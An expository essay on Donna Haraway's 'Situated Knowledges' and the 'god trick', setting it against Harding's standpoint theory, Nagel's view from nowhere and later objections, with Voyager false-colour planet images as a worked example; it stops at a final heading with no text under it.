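# Donna Haraway's "Situated Knowledges" and the critique of the "god trick"

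## The dispute about objectivity in feminism before 1988

*Situated Knowledges* (1988) is an essay on scientific objectivity by Donna Haraway, an American historian of science. Haraway argues that people can see the world objectively only from a particular place, with a particular body and instruments, and that they are accountable for what they see from there. She calls the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere the "god trick".

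Haraway trained as a biologist before turning to the history of science. By 1988 many feminists knew her for "A Manifesto for Cyborgs" (1985), which used the cyborg, part organism and part machine, to argue against basing politics on one fixed idea of Woman. "Situated Knowledges" began as a commentary on Sandra Harding's *The Science Question in Feminism* (1986), which Haraway gave at the March 1987 meeting of the American Philosophical Association's Western Division in San Francisco. The essay's subtitle, "The Science Question in Feminism and the Privilege of Partial Perspective", includes Harding's title. Harding, a philosopher at the University of Delaware, had tried to sort out a dispute among feminists about what makes one account of the world better than another, and Haraway's essay is hard to follow without knowing how Harding sorted it.

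### The paradox of political research

By the mid-1980s feminist researchers had collected a good deal of evidence of sexist bias in biology and the social sciences. In one well-known case from psychology, Lawrence Kohlberg studied moral development using boys almost exclusively, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology*. His team ranked reasoning from a general principle to a particular judgment as mature. Girls faced with a moral conflict often talked about negotiating and keeping relationships going, which the team put at an earlier stage. Carol Gilligan objected in *In a Different Voice* (1982) that the girls' reasoning complemented the boys' and was not necessarily inferior.

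Harding thought a better sample would often not fix this, because the trouble started earlier, when scientists decided what needed explaining and what was puzzling about it. In the fields she reviewed, they had mostly picked what puzzled men. Theories answer problems, methods depend on theories, and observations depend on methods, so a bias in the choice of problem can reach the data even if everyone is careful.

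This was awkward for the critics, because if values shape research at every level, they also shape feminist research, and feminists were open about their values. Harding noted on page 24 of her book that feminism is a political movement, yet many claims by researchers with feminist motives looked better supported by the evidence than the claims they were meant to replace. "How can such politicized research be increasing the objectivity of inquiry?" she asked. A sceptic could easily reply that a new bias had replaced an old one. Some anthropologists centred their account of human evolution on man the hunter, and others now centred theirs on woman the gatherer. If only loyalty to one's own sex could decide between these accounts, the feminists had gained nothing.

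Harding wrote that no feminist researcher holds that sexist and antisexist claims are equally plausible, but she admitted that feminists were ambivalent about why. Haraway had already asked in 1981, in a list of questions that Harding quotes at length, whether feminists should adopt something like traditional realism or deny that anyone has access to a real world. The same scientists often did both, citing facts against sexist biology while doubting that anyone could perceive a reality apart from socially made languages and beliefs.

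### Harding's three answers

Feminist empiricists gave the most modest answer. They held that sexism is a prejudice like any other, and that scientists can remove it by following the existing rules of research more strictly. In their view, the women's movement helps by bringing more women into science, because women are more likely than men to notice when a study treats men as representative of the whole species. Harding (1993) later explained in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* that she had coined the label. The biologists and social scientists she had in mind had no name for their philosophy, since they thought they were just doing carefully what any good scientist should do.

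Feminist empiricism is attractive because it corrects the mistakes of science and keeps everything else. Harding objected that it undermines the empiricism it starts from. Empiricists hold that the researcher's identity makes no difference, because the method filters out personal bias. If women, or feminists of either sex, do better research as a group, then the method was not filtering out that bias. Empiricists also apply their rules to testing hypotheses but not to choosing problems, where Harding had found a main source of bias. In some cases, she added, researchers seemed to reach male-centred results by following the rules. These are good objections to the claim that the old rules are enough. They are weaker against an empiricist who is willing to revise the rules, for instance by opening the choice of problems to criticism too.

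Standpoint theorists responded to the paradox by arguing that men's dominant position gives them a partial and distorted picture of social life, while women's subordinate position makes a fuller picture possible, provided that women come to understand that position through politics. On this view, politics helps explain why the research improved. Harding saw two difficulties. The first is that the argument will not persuade people who believe the observer's identity is irrelevant, as most natural scientists do. The second arises within feminism, because women differ by class, race and country. Harding asked whether Black and white women, or American and Nigerian women, would each need their own standpoint.

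Feminist postmodernists started from that second difficulty. The political theorist Jane Flax suspected that reality has a single structure only from the perspective of a master able to impose one. Postmodernists therefore stopped looking for the one position from which women see truly. They wanted to begin from what Harding called "fractured identities" (Black feminist, socialist feminist and so on) and look for solidarity between them. Harding described this as an agenda for a solution, whereas the other two approaches were relatively well developed, and she doubted that feminists could risk adopting it. Their opponents had states, armies and industries behind them, along with a confident story about how the world is, and feminists who had renounced telling a true story might have nothing to put up against it. She also noticed that Flax had trouble keeping to the postmodernist programme.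 Flax wrote that gender relations are social relations of domination and that nature does not determine them, which sounds very much like a claim that some beliefs about gender are true and others false.

### From Hegel's slave to women's work

Standpoint theory has the longest history of the three, and Haraway took the most from it. It goes back to Hegel's account of a master and a slave. The master lives off the slave's labour and sees it only as an extension of his own will. The slave gains a kind of self-consciousness by struggling with the master and working directly on the material world. Later readers concluded that people understand oppression better from the slave's position than from the master's.

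Marx and Engels, and later the Hungarian Marxist Georg Lukács, applied this lesson to factory workers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* lists several reasons why workers were supposed to understand capitalism better than its owners do. Workers suffer under the system, so they have an interest in finding out whom it serves. They are central to production and know it at first hand. They deal with goods as things people use, while capitalists deal with them in terms of price. Workers gain this advantage only when they collectively understand their role in the system.

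The political theorist Nancy Hartsock applied the same form of argument to a different kind of work. *The Feminist Standpoint* (Hartsock, 1983) starts from Marx's proposal that only one of the two great classes is in a position to see class society correctly. In Harding's summary, it argues that Marx left out most of what women do. Women produce food, clothing and shelter at home, often on top of a paid job, and this keeps them in constant contact with materials that change and have to be handled. They also raise children, which differs from making an object because it means gradually giving up control of the child. Hartsock thought Marx's idea of production could not accommodate this kind of work.

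Hartsock also drew on object-relations theory, a branch of psychoanalysis concerned with how infants come to separate themselves from their caregivers. She argued that where only women look after infants, boys learn to be men by setting themselves apart from their mothers, and they grow up seeing themselves as isolated and thinking of the world in abstractions. She called the result "abstract masculinity" and held that it reverses the proper order of things. Her example was the feminist Simone de Beauvoir's claim that man is raised above the animal by risking life, not by giving it.

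Hartsock argued that the people who run a society can arrange it to fit their own view, so that women have to live inside that view too. Once law and custom have kept women out of public life for long enough, housework looks natural to nearly everybody, including those who do it. Women don't see past this by nature; it takes analysis and political struggle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* therefore distinguishes a perspective, which anyone has because of their position in society, from a standpoint, which a group has to achieve. Critics often missed the distinction. Alison Wylie reports in *Why Standpoint Matters* that Hartsock and the sociologist Dorothy Smith were "appalled" to find readers taking their Marxist arguments for claims about women's essence. But the critics had some grounds for their reading, because the psychoanalytic part of Hartsock's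 argument does assume that boys and girls grow up in much the same way across classes and cultures.

Haraway had reservations about the Marxist inheritance. On page 578 she complained that humanistic Marxists built their theory on man's domination of nature and could not write the history of anything women did without a wage. She still valued the tradition because it gave feminists a way to criticise the powerful and insist on embodiment without accepting relativism.

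### The temptation of strong social constructionism

Haraway was also drawn to work from outside feminism. In the 1970s and 1980s, some sociologists and anthropologists studied how scientists work and found that it had little to do with the scientific method described in textbooks. Haraway's notes cite collections edited by Karin Knorr-Cetina and Michael Mulkay and by Wiebe Bijker and colleagues, and above all the French scholar Bruno Latour. In her paraphrase of Latour, facts are like trains that run only on tracks somebody has laid outward from the laboratory, and whoever controls the railway controls the country around it.

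The strong form of social constructionism, as Haraway describes it on pages 576 and 577, holds that no insider's view deserves special trust, because the lines people draw between those who know and those who don't are "power moves, not moves toward truth". It treats science as a kind of persuasion. Researchers use facts and instruments, among other means, to convince the people who matter that the knowledge they have manufactured leads to a power those people want. Haraway deliberately exaggerates the doctrine, and in a note she refers readers to the historian Hayden White for a "noncartoon version". Her two pages are therefore much better evidence of how the doctrine looked to a feminist who had tried it out than of what any one sociologist believed.

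Strong constructionism had looked very attractive. Showing that particular studies were biased "proved too easy anyhow", Haraway writes on page 578, and it left the rest of science unchallenged, since a scientist could concede the bad studies and defend the good ones. Strong constructionism ruled out that defense, because if every layer of scientific knowledge is the product of a particular history, people can contest every layer, including biological claims about what women are.

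The constructionist argument also undermined feminists' own claims about bodies and the world. It gave them an excuse to stop learning physics or repairing their own cars: "They're just texts anyway, so let the boys have them back." Haraway also disliked the constructionists' image of knowledge as a field of force on which players knock each other out to stay in the game, which sounded military to her. She says that Hartsock's concept of abstract masculinity had already made the enemy clear, so here she was using standpoint theory against constructionism.

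Haraway reduces Harding's three answers to two, which she describes as the ends of a greased pole (p. 580). One end is radical constructivism. The other is "feminist critical empiricism", her term for the whole effort to keep a usable notion of objectivity, including both its Marxist and its empiricist parts. She says that she and most other feminists in the debate had been holding on to both ends. She wanted an account of how every claim to knowledge, and everyone who makes one, depends on history, together with "a no-nonsense commitment to faithful accounts of a 'real' world" (p. 579). She calls this combination contradictory and necessary.

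### Nagel's view from nowhere

On page 576, Haraway criticizes the disembodied objectivity found in elementary textbooks and "technoscience booster literature", which she says hardly anyone believes except nonscientists and "a few very trusting philosophers". Her phrase "gaze from nowhere" resembles the title of the philosopher Thomas Nagel's book *The View from Nowhere* (1986), but she does not mention Nagel in the text or the notes.

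Nagel's own position is much more cautious than his title. In *The Limits of Objectivity*, lectures given at Oxford, Nagel (1979) described objectivity as a method of understanding. A person steps back from a view of the world and forms a new conception that includes the old view, and the person who held it, as things to be explained. The person can then step back from the new conception too, so objectivity comes in degrees. Physics is the method's great success. People first noticed that their perceptions come from things acting on their bodies. Then they realised that the properties responsible need not resemble how things look or feel. Finally they tried to describe those properties without relying on any creature's senses, which removed colours and tastes and left a mathematical structure. In principle, a rational being with quite different senses could learn the same physics.

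But the experiences that people set aside to reach an objective view still exist, and a description without any point of view cannot account for them. Nagel thought that we can partly understand minds objectively by thinking of ourselves as one point of view among many, but that this understanding must stay incomplete, however powerful the intelligence that attempts it. He wrote that "not all reality is objective" and that some things are better understood from a less detached point of view. Bernard Williams found the same view in Nagel's 1986 book, which he reviewed in *A Passion for the Beyond*, and mentions that Nagel even asked how scrambled eggs taste to a cockroach.

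Nagel never claimed that anyone could see everything from nowhere, and Haraway agrees with him on that. They disagree about what makes a view more objective. For Nagel it is always detachment, even where detachment isn't the best way to understand something. He was also thinking of the viewpoints of human beings, bats and cockroaches. In the opening part of the lectures, on the mind, he doesn't ask what was Haraway's main question, whether some people's viewpoints are treated as no viewpoint at all because those people are in charge.

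## What Haraway argued in 1988

Haraway wanted to keep the word "objectivity". She writes on page 581, "Feminist objectivity means quite simply situated knowledges," and spends much of the essay explaining why knowledge that comes from a particular place, body and set of instruments deserves to be called objective.

Haraway wants to combine historical contingency, which believers in disembodied objectivity leave out, with faithful accounts of a real world, which strong constructionists leave out. On the need for faithful accounts, she sides with working scientists, who "mostly believe they are describing and discovering things" (p. 579). She also accepts that scientists look for results that apply beyond the setting that produced them. Science has always involved a search for translation, she writes, and it becomes reductionism only when everybody has to translate into the same language,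 much as money puts every good on one scale (p. 580). Although critics would later call her a relativist, she wants "enforceable, reliable accounts of things".

### Reclaiming vision

Many feminists of the time distrusted sight as a model for knowledge. People can look at a thing from a distance without touching it or being seen, so it is easy to imagine a viewer with no body. Haraway attributes this fantasy to people in what she calls unmarked positions. People treat these positions as the norm and so don't notice them as positions; her examples are "Man and White" (p. 581). English speakers, for instance, say "woman doctor" but hardly ever "man doctor". People in an unmarked position can describe everyone else without being described themselves, and others don't recognize their view as one view among many.

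Haraway argued that new instruments can make a fantasy, "the god trick of seeing everything from nowhere," look like everyday practice. She gives a long list on page 581, including ultrasound, electron microscopes, satellites and a camera for filming the gut of a worm that lives at a deep-sea vent.

Haraway reclaimed the visual metaphor, arguing that all seeing requires an eye or a device and that none of these takes in the world passively. "There is no unmediated photograph," she writes. She says on page 583 that she learned this partly from walking her dogs. Dogs have few retinal cells for colour and no fovea (the spot that gives humans sharp central vision), but a large part of their brain deals with smell. Insects' compound eyes and spy satellite cameras select and translate in other ways.

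### The colour pictures of the planets

Her main example is a coffee-table book, the National Geographic Society's centenary volume. Its last two chapters cover space and "inner space". Technicians had put together the first chapter's many colour pictures of the outer planets from digital signals, and the second chapter shows immune cells and viruses. The book presents these images both as heroic technical feats and as plain records of what is there (p. 582). Haraway doesn't explain how any such picture was made, but NASA's records make it possible to do so for Uranus, which the Voyager 2 probe photographed on 17 January 1986.

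Voyager's staff first had to decide what light to admit. Each camera had a wheel of eight filters in front of it that turned on command from Earth, according to the PDS Atmospheres Node, a NASA data archive, which also describes the cameras as "red-blind". No Voyager camera took a colour picture, because light passed through one filter and fell on a television tube that registered only brightness. According to the *Voyager 1 Wide Angle Camera Description*, which covers the type of tube in all the Voyager cameras, the electronics read each image as 800 lines of 800 points and recorded the brightness of each point as an eight-bit number, which allows 256 shades.

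NASA had planned the mission for Jupiter and Saturn. At Uranus the sunlight was fainter and the radio link poorer, so the team used longer exposures, swung the camera to prevent smearing, and had fewer ways of sending images home. Each camera shaded and bent its images differently, and staff on Earth had to correct for this. They had measured these faults before launch and generated no new correction files at Uranus.

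Somebody then had to choose the colours. *Uranus in True and False Color* (1996), a caption from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, describes two pictures that the laboratory made from that day's images. The first combines exposures through blue, green and orange filters to show Uranus as human eyes would see it from the spacecraft, a blue-green disc with very slight contrasts. The second displays ultraviolet, violet and orange exposures as blue, green and red, and greatly exaggerates the contrast. It shows a dark hood over the planet's pole with paler rings around it, possibly bands of brownish haze. It also shows a bright orange and yellow strip along the lower edge, but this is an artifact of the processing, and the real edge is dark and even in colour.

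A reader who sees the second picture without its caption can't tell the rings from the strip. Viewers of the finished picture can't tell that the blue represents ultraviolet light, that somebody increased the contrast, or that what looks like a discovery is an error. Less is hidden in the "true" picture, but it shows what a human eye would have seen from 9.1 million kilometres from the planet, and a dog on board would have seen something different.

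The pictures are still useful. The false colours brought out bands that a human eye would probably miss, and JPL explains the main choices in the caption. Haraway objects to presenting such images as coffee-table pictures. She wants people to take them as lessons in "elaborate specificity and difference" (p. 583), and a good caption is a first step towards that.

When Voyager 2 reached Neptune in 1989, the year after the essay came out, the team stretched the contrast of the early pictures to show clouds and winds, which made the planet look too blue. Planetary scientists knew this and the published captions explained it, but the distinction "had become lost over time", Patrick Irwin said in the University of Oxford's *New images reveal what Neptune and Uranus really look like* (2024). Irwin's team rebalanced the old pictures using newer instruments that record a continuous spectrum at every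 point, and found that both planets are a similar greenish blue. The case supports Haraway's complaint about stories told without keeping track of how people made them (p. 579). It also counts against the view that mediated images can't be right or wrong, because better instruments corrected the mistake.

Colour choices can matter inside science too. JPL's *Io Surface Deposits and Volcano* (1999), the caption to a Voyager picture of Jupiter's moon Io, attributes the reddish and orangish colours to probable deposits of sulphur compounds and other materials. But Io's apparent colour depends heavily on whether the violet or the blue filter is used for a picture's blue channel, according to The Planetary Society's *Voyager camera filter response compared to Io albedo*. In *What Color Is It?*, the astronomer Andrew T. Young rated human colour vision "considerably superior to Voyager TV data" as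 a guide to what planetary surfaces are made of. The later Galileo probe did find red patches near Io's volcanoes, as JPL's *Wandering Plumes, Seeing Red and Slip Sliding Away on Io* reports, so the colours were not pure invention, but nobody could have known how far to trust them without knowing about the filters.

### Why only a partial view can be objective

On page 583 Haraway concludes that "only partial perspective promises objective vision". This doesn't follow without another premise about what objectivity requires. If every view comes from somewhere, then every view is partial, including the careless and dishonest ones, so partiality can't be what makes some of them objective. Haraway supplies the missing premise only in pieces. She writes that situated knowledge allows people to "become answerable for what we learn how to see". Further down the page, she calls claims irresponsible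 when nobody can locate them, and explains that irresponsible means "unable to be called into account".

Together, these points make a decent argument. Other people can check a claim and hold someone responsible for it only if they can find out who was looking, from what position and through which instrument. Anyone who performs the god trick withholds that information, so a claim needs a known location before it can be objective. For example, people could identify the strip on Uranus as an artifact because they knew how the picture had been made. A known location is not enough by itself, and Haraway adds that "not just any partial perspective will do" (p. 585).

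The premise is less convincing for claims that anyone can test for themselves. If an unsigned note gives the date of the next eclipse, people can check it by watching the sky, and it makes no difference who wrote it. Haraway could answer that the people watching are somewhere too, and that everyone else relies on their report. That is fair, but it concerns where the evidence came from rather than who made the claim. Her premise is strongest where checking is difficult, or where experts use a claim to decide what happens to somebody. "These are claims on people's lives," she writes on page 589. A person who loses a job because of an expert's finding has good reason to ask who made it and how.

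### Relativism as a second god trick

Haraway rejects the relativist conclusion that all views are equally good because all are partial. She writes, "Relativism is a way of being nowhere while claiming to be everywhere equally" (p. 584). Relativists who declare two accounts equally valid have compared them from a position that supposedly belongs to neither. They have no stake in the accounts, and nobody can ask them to defend either one. Haraway calls both relativism and the claim to know everything god tricks because both let people escape questions in this way.

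This argument works against relativists who survey every position from above. A more modest relativist might admit to having a particular position and say only that the two accounts seem impossible to rank from there. Haraway would have to answer that this relativist should talk to people in other positions and try again. Her alternative is roughly this kind of exchange, in which people with partial and locatable views criticise each other's views and build up "shared conversations in epistemology". On page 588 she charts universal rationality and master theory on one side and local knowledges on the other, then immediately warns readers against the chart because it makes the two sides look like equal options that exclude each other.

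Haraway's stated goal on page 590 is "better accounts of the world", although the essay has a reputation as an attack on objectivity or on science. "Only the god trick is forbidden," she writes on page 589. On the same page she complains that "antiscience ideology" caricatures physics and mathematics. Her target there is the dream of perfect knowledge in military research, and her example is Star Wars, Ronald Reagan's planned defence against nuclear missiles.

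Haraway has had to repeat the point ever since. In a 2019 interview with Logic, *A Giant Bumptious Litter*, she said that "truth is perspectival" had never been her position or that of her colleagues. She recalled a conference in Brazil where the biologist Stephen Glickman took her and Bruno Latour aside and kindly asked whether they believed in reality. She also conceded that they had "invited those misreadings" and could have listened more carefully to their critics. In Laura Flanders' *Donna Haraway on Cyborgs Oddkin Resisting the Monoculture of the Mind* (2026), she traced the idea of situated knowledges to the Vietnam War period, when she was teaching students of fashion design and tourism management and first came across electronic warfare. She said she never sympathized with an anti-technology view. Her recollections decades later are weak evidence of what the 1988 essay means, but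 they match its text.

### Views from below

Haraway thinks some partial perspectives are better than others. Like the standpoint theorists, she sees good reason to expect better vision from below, from the positions of people without power (p. 583). She argues that such people have been on the receiving end of the god trick and know how the powerful deny, forget and leave things out. For instance, someone whose complaint never made it into an official file is likely to wonder what else is missing from it.

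Haraway cautions that the standpoints of the subjugated are "not 'innocent' positions" (p. 584) and need the same critical examination as any others. Intellectuals may romanticise the view from below, or claim to speak from it without living there. The people who do live there also have to learn to see from it, since nobody has direct access even to themselves (p. 585). Some of them want to take over the master's position, and a few succeed (pp. 586–587). Haraway writes, "Identity, including self-identity, does not produce science; critical positioning does" (p. 586). She also argues that there is no single feminist standpoint, because a map of people's positions needs too many dimensions (p. 590).

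These statements are in tension. If a low position improves people's vision, then who they are seems to matter a great deal, yet Haraway denies that identity yields knowledge. Part of her answer is that subjugation "might be a visual clue" (p. 586) about where to look first. What people find there still has to withstand criticism.

The rest of Haraway's answer is "partial connection", a phrase close to the title of a lecture she cites by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. On page 586 she argues that no one has a single, complete identity. Trächtler (2024), in *The world as witty agent*, gives the example of a scientist who is oppressed as a woman but dominant as a white, upper-class European. If each person did have one complete identity, people could know a position only by being in it, and the best knower would be whoever was oppressed in every way. Haraway says there is no such person,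 and she criticises feminists who looked for one in an idealised "Third World Woman". Because people's identities are mixed, they can connect with others in some respects and not in others, and so "see together without claiming to be another". The scientist in Trächtler's example can work with poorer women on a problem they share and compare what each of them has noticed, without pretending to speak as one of them.

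This explains how a group could see more than its members do without anyone seeing everything, but it helps less when two groups that can both claim to see from below disagree about the facts. Haraway recommends "power-sensitive conversation" (p. 590) but gives no rule for ending one. She also wants perspectives that promise knowledge for building a world with less domination (p. 585), but this is a political test that a false account could pass.

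Haraway's point about identity is often forgotten. In their introduction to *Savoirs situés* (2026), a new French edition of the essay, Baptiste Lanaspeze and Marin Schaffner remark that people increasingly invoke situated knowledge when listing their gender, race and class, as if these were knowledge in themselves. In an interview that Trächtler quotes, Haraway has called such readings "a little flat".

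Haraway also finds Sandra Harding a little too trusting of people who rebel. Harding had claimed that movements of social revolution did the most to improve science. On page 587 Haraway suggests reading this as a claim about new ways of positioning the observer, but wishes Harding had kept in mind that a revolution, in science or in politics, doesn't always set people free. She proposes asking about "the science question in the military" as well. Harding had also divided gender into symbolism, the division of labour and individual identity, and Haraway points out in a note that these need not vary together. A society might draw a very sharp symbolic contrast between men and women without dividing their work sharply, and the contrast might have more to do with race.

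Haraway is otherwise generous. She takes Harding's wish for a better science and an acceptance of difference to mean that objectivity needs both hope and severe criticism (p. 585).

### The world as coyote

The last part of the essay, from page 591, turns from the person who knows to the thing known. Feminists had been wary of objectivity partly because an "object" sounds passive. Biologists' accounts of sex seemed to leave them with two bad choices. They could accept sex as a fixed fact that determines how women live, or they could treat the body as "a blank page for social inscriptions" (p. 591) and give up biology. Haraway blames both on an old habit of treating the thing known as raw material for an active knower.

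Haraway proposes that people picture the object of knowledge "as an actor and agent" (p. 592). This is easy to accept in the social sciences, where the people under study answer back and change the research. She extends it to every science, where it is harder to see what it would mean for an object such as a planet to act. Trächtler connects the idea with Latour's very broad definition of an actor as anything that makes a difference to a course of events, including a hammer. Trächtler admits that this definition makes the claim true but close to trivial, so she looks for a stronger one in Haraway's figure of the coyote.

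Coyote is a trickster in Native American stories from the Southwest. Haraway uses him to represent the situation of researchers who "give up mastery but keep searching for fidelity" (pp. 593–594), knowing that the world will fool them anyway. (She later said that one must be very suspicious when white feminists, herself included, borrow such symbols.) Trächtler illustrates the idea with a story from Karen Barad's work on quantum physics. In 1922 Otto Stern and Walther Gerlach sent a beam of silver atoms through a magnet to find out whether it would split in two. Gerlach saw nothing on the glass plate. The traces appeared when Stern came near, because he smoked cheap cigars and the sulphur on his breath turned the silver black. The physicists neither invented the result nor controlled how it appeared. A traditional realist could tell the same story and say that the silver was on the plate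 all along.

Haraway's example is primatology, on which she was finishing a book, *Primate Visions*. In the previous couple of decades, a number of researchers, many of them women, had revised the scientific picture of female primates. The female in the newer accounts has "almost no passive properties left" (p. 594) and shapes what happens around her. Haraway sees this as a model for feminist research, but adds that the new accounts, though they suit her politics, are not "simply true" or beyond dispute.

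Haraway calls such an object a "material-semiotic actor" (p. 595), meaning a physical thing that also helps to generate the meanings people find in it. She adapted the idea from Katie King's account of how poems come to count as literature through a combination of art, business and technology. Similarly, biological bodies as scientists know them emerge from a combination of research, writing, medicine, commerce and imaging equipment (p. 596). In the interview with Logic, she said more simply that organisms in the laboratory are "made but not made up".

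Haraway says on page 593 that her approach "is not a version of 'realism'", which she considers a poor way of engaging with an active world. She seems to mean the belief that the world is passive and simply there to be described. Many philosophers who call themselves realists believe only that there is a world whose nature doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it, and they can accept that it is full of surprises. They would find it harder to accept her claims on page 595 that objects "do not preexist as such" and that people draw their boundaries through "mapping practices". A realist can agree if she means only that biologists decide where one organism ends and the next begins, but will object if she means that there was no organism there before they decided. Haraway doesn't clearly choose between these readings.

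## Harding's version of the idea and the objections to both

Harding built on Haraway's essay in turn. *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (1993) uses Haraway's definition of feminist objectivity as its epigraph, and on page 57 Harding borrows the term "God-trick" to say that standpoint theorists do not claim to perform it. She agreed with Haraway that all beliefs, including those scientists have tested thoroughly, carry traces of the community they come from. She added an explanation of why the usual tests miss some of these traces, and a procedure for finding them.

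### The bias that repetition leaves in

Scientists guard against personal bias by having other people repeat their work. Harding thinks this works fairly well for values on which the observers differ, because the differences show up when they all observe the same thing. She admits in a note that she is idealising, since fraud and carelessness often get through. Repetition does nothing about values that all the observers share, because these distort every result in the same way, and no rule of scientific method requires researchers to find a colleague who lacks them.

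A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that each reading has three parts:

reading = truth + shared bias + individual error

Suppose five anthropologists estimate what percentage of a community's food comes from hunting. The true figure is 40%. All five grew up thinking of gathering as a kind of housework, so they undercount it, which adds 15 points to each estimate. Their individual errors are +3, −2, +1, −3 and +1, so their estimates are 58, 53, 56, 52 and 56. The average is 55, because the individual errors cancel out but the shared 15-point error doesn't. If 500 anthropologists with the same upbringing made estimates, the average would still be about 55, and everyone would be much more confident in it.

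Now suppose that a second team, whose members have done a lot of gathering themselves, produces estimates that average 40. Pooling the two equal-sized teams gives 47.5, which is also wrong. The second team helps because the 15-point gap gives people a reason to weigh the food. They have to weigh it because the estimates alone don't show whether the first team undercounted gathering or the second undercounted hunting. Harding's mechanism explains how people can discover a shared assumption, but not how they can determine whose assumption is at fault.

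Instruments can also introduce a shared bias. A hundred people looking at the same false-colour picture of Uranus would all see the bright strip along its edge, even though the strip is an artefact.

### Strong objectivity

Harding thought the ordinary standard of objectivity was too weak, and called her own "strong objectivity". It requires researchers to put themselves "on the same critical, causal plane" as the things they study (p. 69). If they would look for the social causes of a tribe's beliefs about food, they should also look for the social causes of their own beliefs. Harding called this "strong reflexivity" and applied it to every stage of research, from choosing a problem and forming hypotheses to deciding when to stop and how to report the results. She also thought the ordinary standard was too demanding in one respect. It requires scientists to eliminate all social values, but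 she thought some, such as democratic values, had a record of making research less distorted.

People are bad at noticing assumptions that everyone around them shares, so self-examination reveals few of them. Harding therefore tells researchers to "start thought from marginalized lives". Her main example comes from Dorothy Smith. Women do most of the work of looking after bodies (children's, old people's, men's and their own) and the places where those bodies live. This frees men in the ruling groups to spend their days on abstract concepts. The better women do this work, the less these men see it as work. It comes to look like part of nature, as when sociobiologists described altruism as natural in females. A sociologist who starts from women's lives can ask why this work falls mainly to women, and how that affects the economy, the schools and the state.

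Harding says that marginalized lives provide the problems but not the solutions (p. 62). The solutions may be found elsewhere, for instance in the decisions of employers or legislators. The researcher doesn't have to be a woman either. Harding often points out that Hegel was not a slave, and she wanted men to produce original feminist research.

In *Thinking Outside-In*, Hundleby gives an example that is easier to check, from a study of schooling by Alison Griffith and Smith. Anyone who starts from women's lives can see that a child's success at school depends a good deal on adults at home, often mothers, who teach reading, help with homework and enforce bedtimes. Someone who studied only the school would probably credit only the teachers.

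Harding says that such a starting point is necessary for maximum objectivity, though not sufficient (p. 57). "Necessary" seems too strong, because she allows that ordinary research sometimes overturns a shared belief by luck, and in principle research could reach maximum objectivity that way. Her case is better if she means that researchers shouldn't rely on luck.

### Where Harding and Haraway differ

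Harding offers a method for choosing where inquiry starts. Before collecting any data, a research team could ask whose lives its questions come from and whose it has ignored. Haraway offers something closer to an ethic, in which people are answerable for what they see, however they came to look at it. Her essay doesn't give the team a procedure, but others can use it to ask the team to answer for any of its results.

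They also mean somewhat different things by location. For Harding it is mostly a social matter of race, class, gender and the work people do. Haraway includes all this and adds eyes, cameras and filters, so that one astronomer using two filters has two partial views. Harding also had doubts about the visual metaphor that Haraway had worked to reclaim. In a note she says that the image of a journey, in which thought starts from women's lives, causes fewer misunderstandings than the image of a perspective. A perspective sounds like something a person simply has, but people can start a journey from a place where they do not live.

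Harding and Haraway differ most over the thing studied, which Haraway pictured as an active and tricky partner. Harding writes on page 64 that trees, rocks and electrons "do not constitute themselves as historical actors". In her view, scientists meet them only after the wider culture and earlier scientific discussion have given them meanings, and those meanings need critical study too. This claim is more cautious than Haraway's. It also gives nature a smaller role, and a reader of Harding alone might wonder what part the silver atoms played in Stern and Gerlach's experiment.

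Harding and Haraway both reject relativism. One of Harding's examples of a sexist theory is that studying mathematics makes a woman's womb wander, and she denies that this is as true as its opposite (p. 61). She suspects that relativism appeals to dominant groups because the most they can bear to concede is that other people's claims are valid for those people, while their own remain valid for themselves.

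### How to pick the better standpoint

The philosopher Helen Longino raised a serious difficulty in the same 1993 volume as Harding's essay. To know which social position gives a better view, people need a theory of how society works. But standpoint theorists seem to hold that only people with the right standpoint can tell whether such a theory is correct. Longino asked how anyone could identify that standpoint. If the workers' view is better only when judged from the workers' standpoint, nobody outside that standpoint has a reason to adopt it.

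Cormick (2022), in *Can Standpoint Epistemology Avoid Inconsistency, Circularity, and Unnecessariness?*, traces this objection through several versions. Bhikhu Parekh raised it against Marxists in 1982. He also objected that if Marx could find out what capitalism was like before he adopted the workers' standpoint, he didn't need the standpoint. More recently, Natalie Ashton argued that standpoint theorists should accept that their ranking of standpoints also depends on a standpoint. Their theory would then be a form of relativism, which Harding and Haraway both wanted to avoid. People could still rank views, but never from neutral ground.

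Cormick proposes to judge standpoints by their past reliability, as people judge a clock. They check the clock against another source and, if it is accurate, rely on it later when they have no other source. In the invented example, somebody weighs the food in one village, finds that the second team was more accurate, and trusts that team more in the next village, where weighing is impossible. This is not circular, because the check doesn't depend on the standpoint being tested. The standpoint is still useful, because it guides research into things that people don't yet know.

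Cormick's evidence comes from mock-jury experiments by Samuel Sommers, as described by the philosopher José Medina. Half the juries were all white and half were racially mixed. Jurors raised concerns about racism more often in the mixed juries, where white members were more likely than black members to do so. This suggests that the advantage can belong to a group and not only to its marginalized members. But the experiments measured how often jurors raised these concerns, not how often the concerns were justified. Cormick also grants that a few artificial juries are far from enough to support a general claim about research communities.

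The reliability test is the best answer anyone has given to Longino, but people who use it must accept that some facts are accessible to everyone, whatever their standpoint. Haraway can probably accept this more easily than a strict standpoint theorist can, because she treated subjugation only as a clue about where to look.

### The paradox of bias

Sceptics object that feminists who condemn sexist bias and recommend feminist values have only replaced one bias with another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the paradox of bias and sorts the replies into three strategies. All three rely on the claim that values can influence research without pushing evidence aside.

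Some philosophers hold that values help determine which questions researchers ask, while evidence determines the answers. For example, conservatives studying poverty among women tend to look at divorce, while feminists tend to look at low pay and the lack of support for caregivers. Both groups may be right about the causes they study. This view resolves the paradox when the two sides ask different questions, but it helps less when they give conflicting answers to the same one.

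Longino argues instead that no individual has to be free of bias if the community includes people with different biases who can criticise each other effectively. She requires public venues for criticism, shared standards, equal intellectual authority, and a community that changes its views in response to criticism. This fits the calculation above, where the shared 15 points showed up only when people without the same assumption joined in. It also explains why feminists could be right to oppose a uniformly sexist profession without wanting a uniformly feminist one.

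A few philosophers argue more boldly that feminist values are true, so relying on them is no worse than relying on any other truth. But scientists who disagree about politics would have to settle their moral disagreements before they could use this argument, and each side already believes its own values are true.

Elizabeth Anderson suggests that in all such cases researchers may bring values to their work as long as they can still discover that those values rest on a mistake. A woman mathematician testing the claim that women can't do mathematics has to assume that she can, but if she publishes her calculations, others can show that she was wrong.

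### Is the theory itself said from nowhere?

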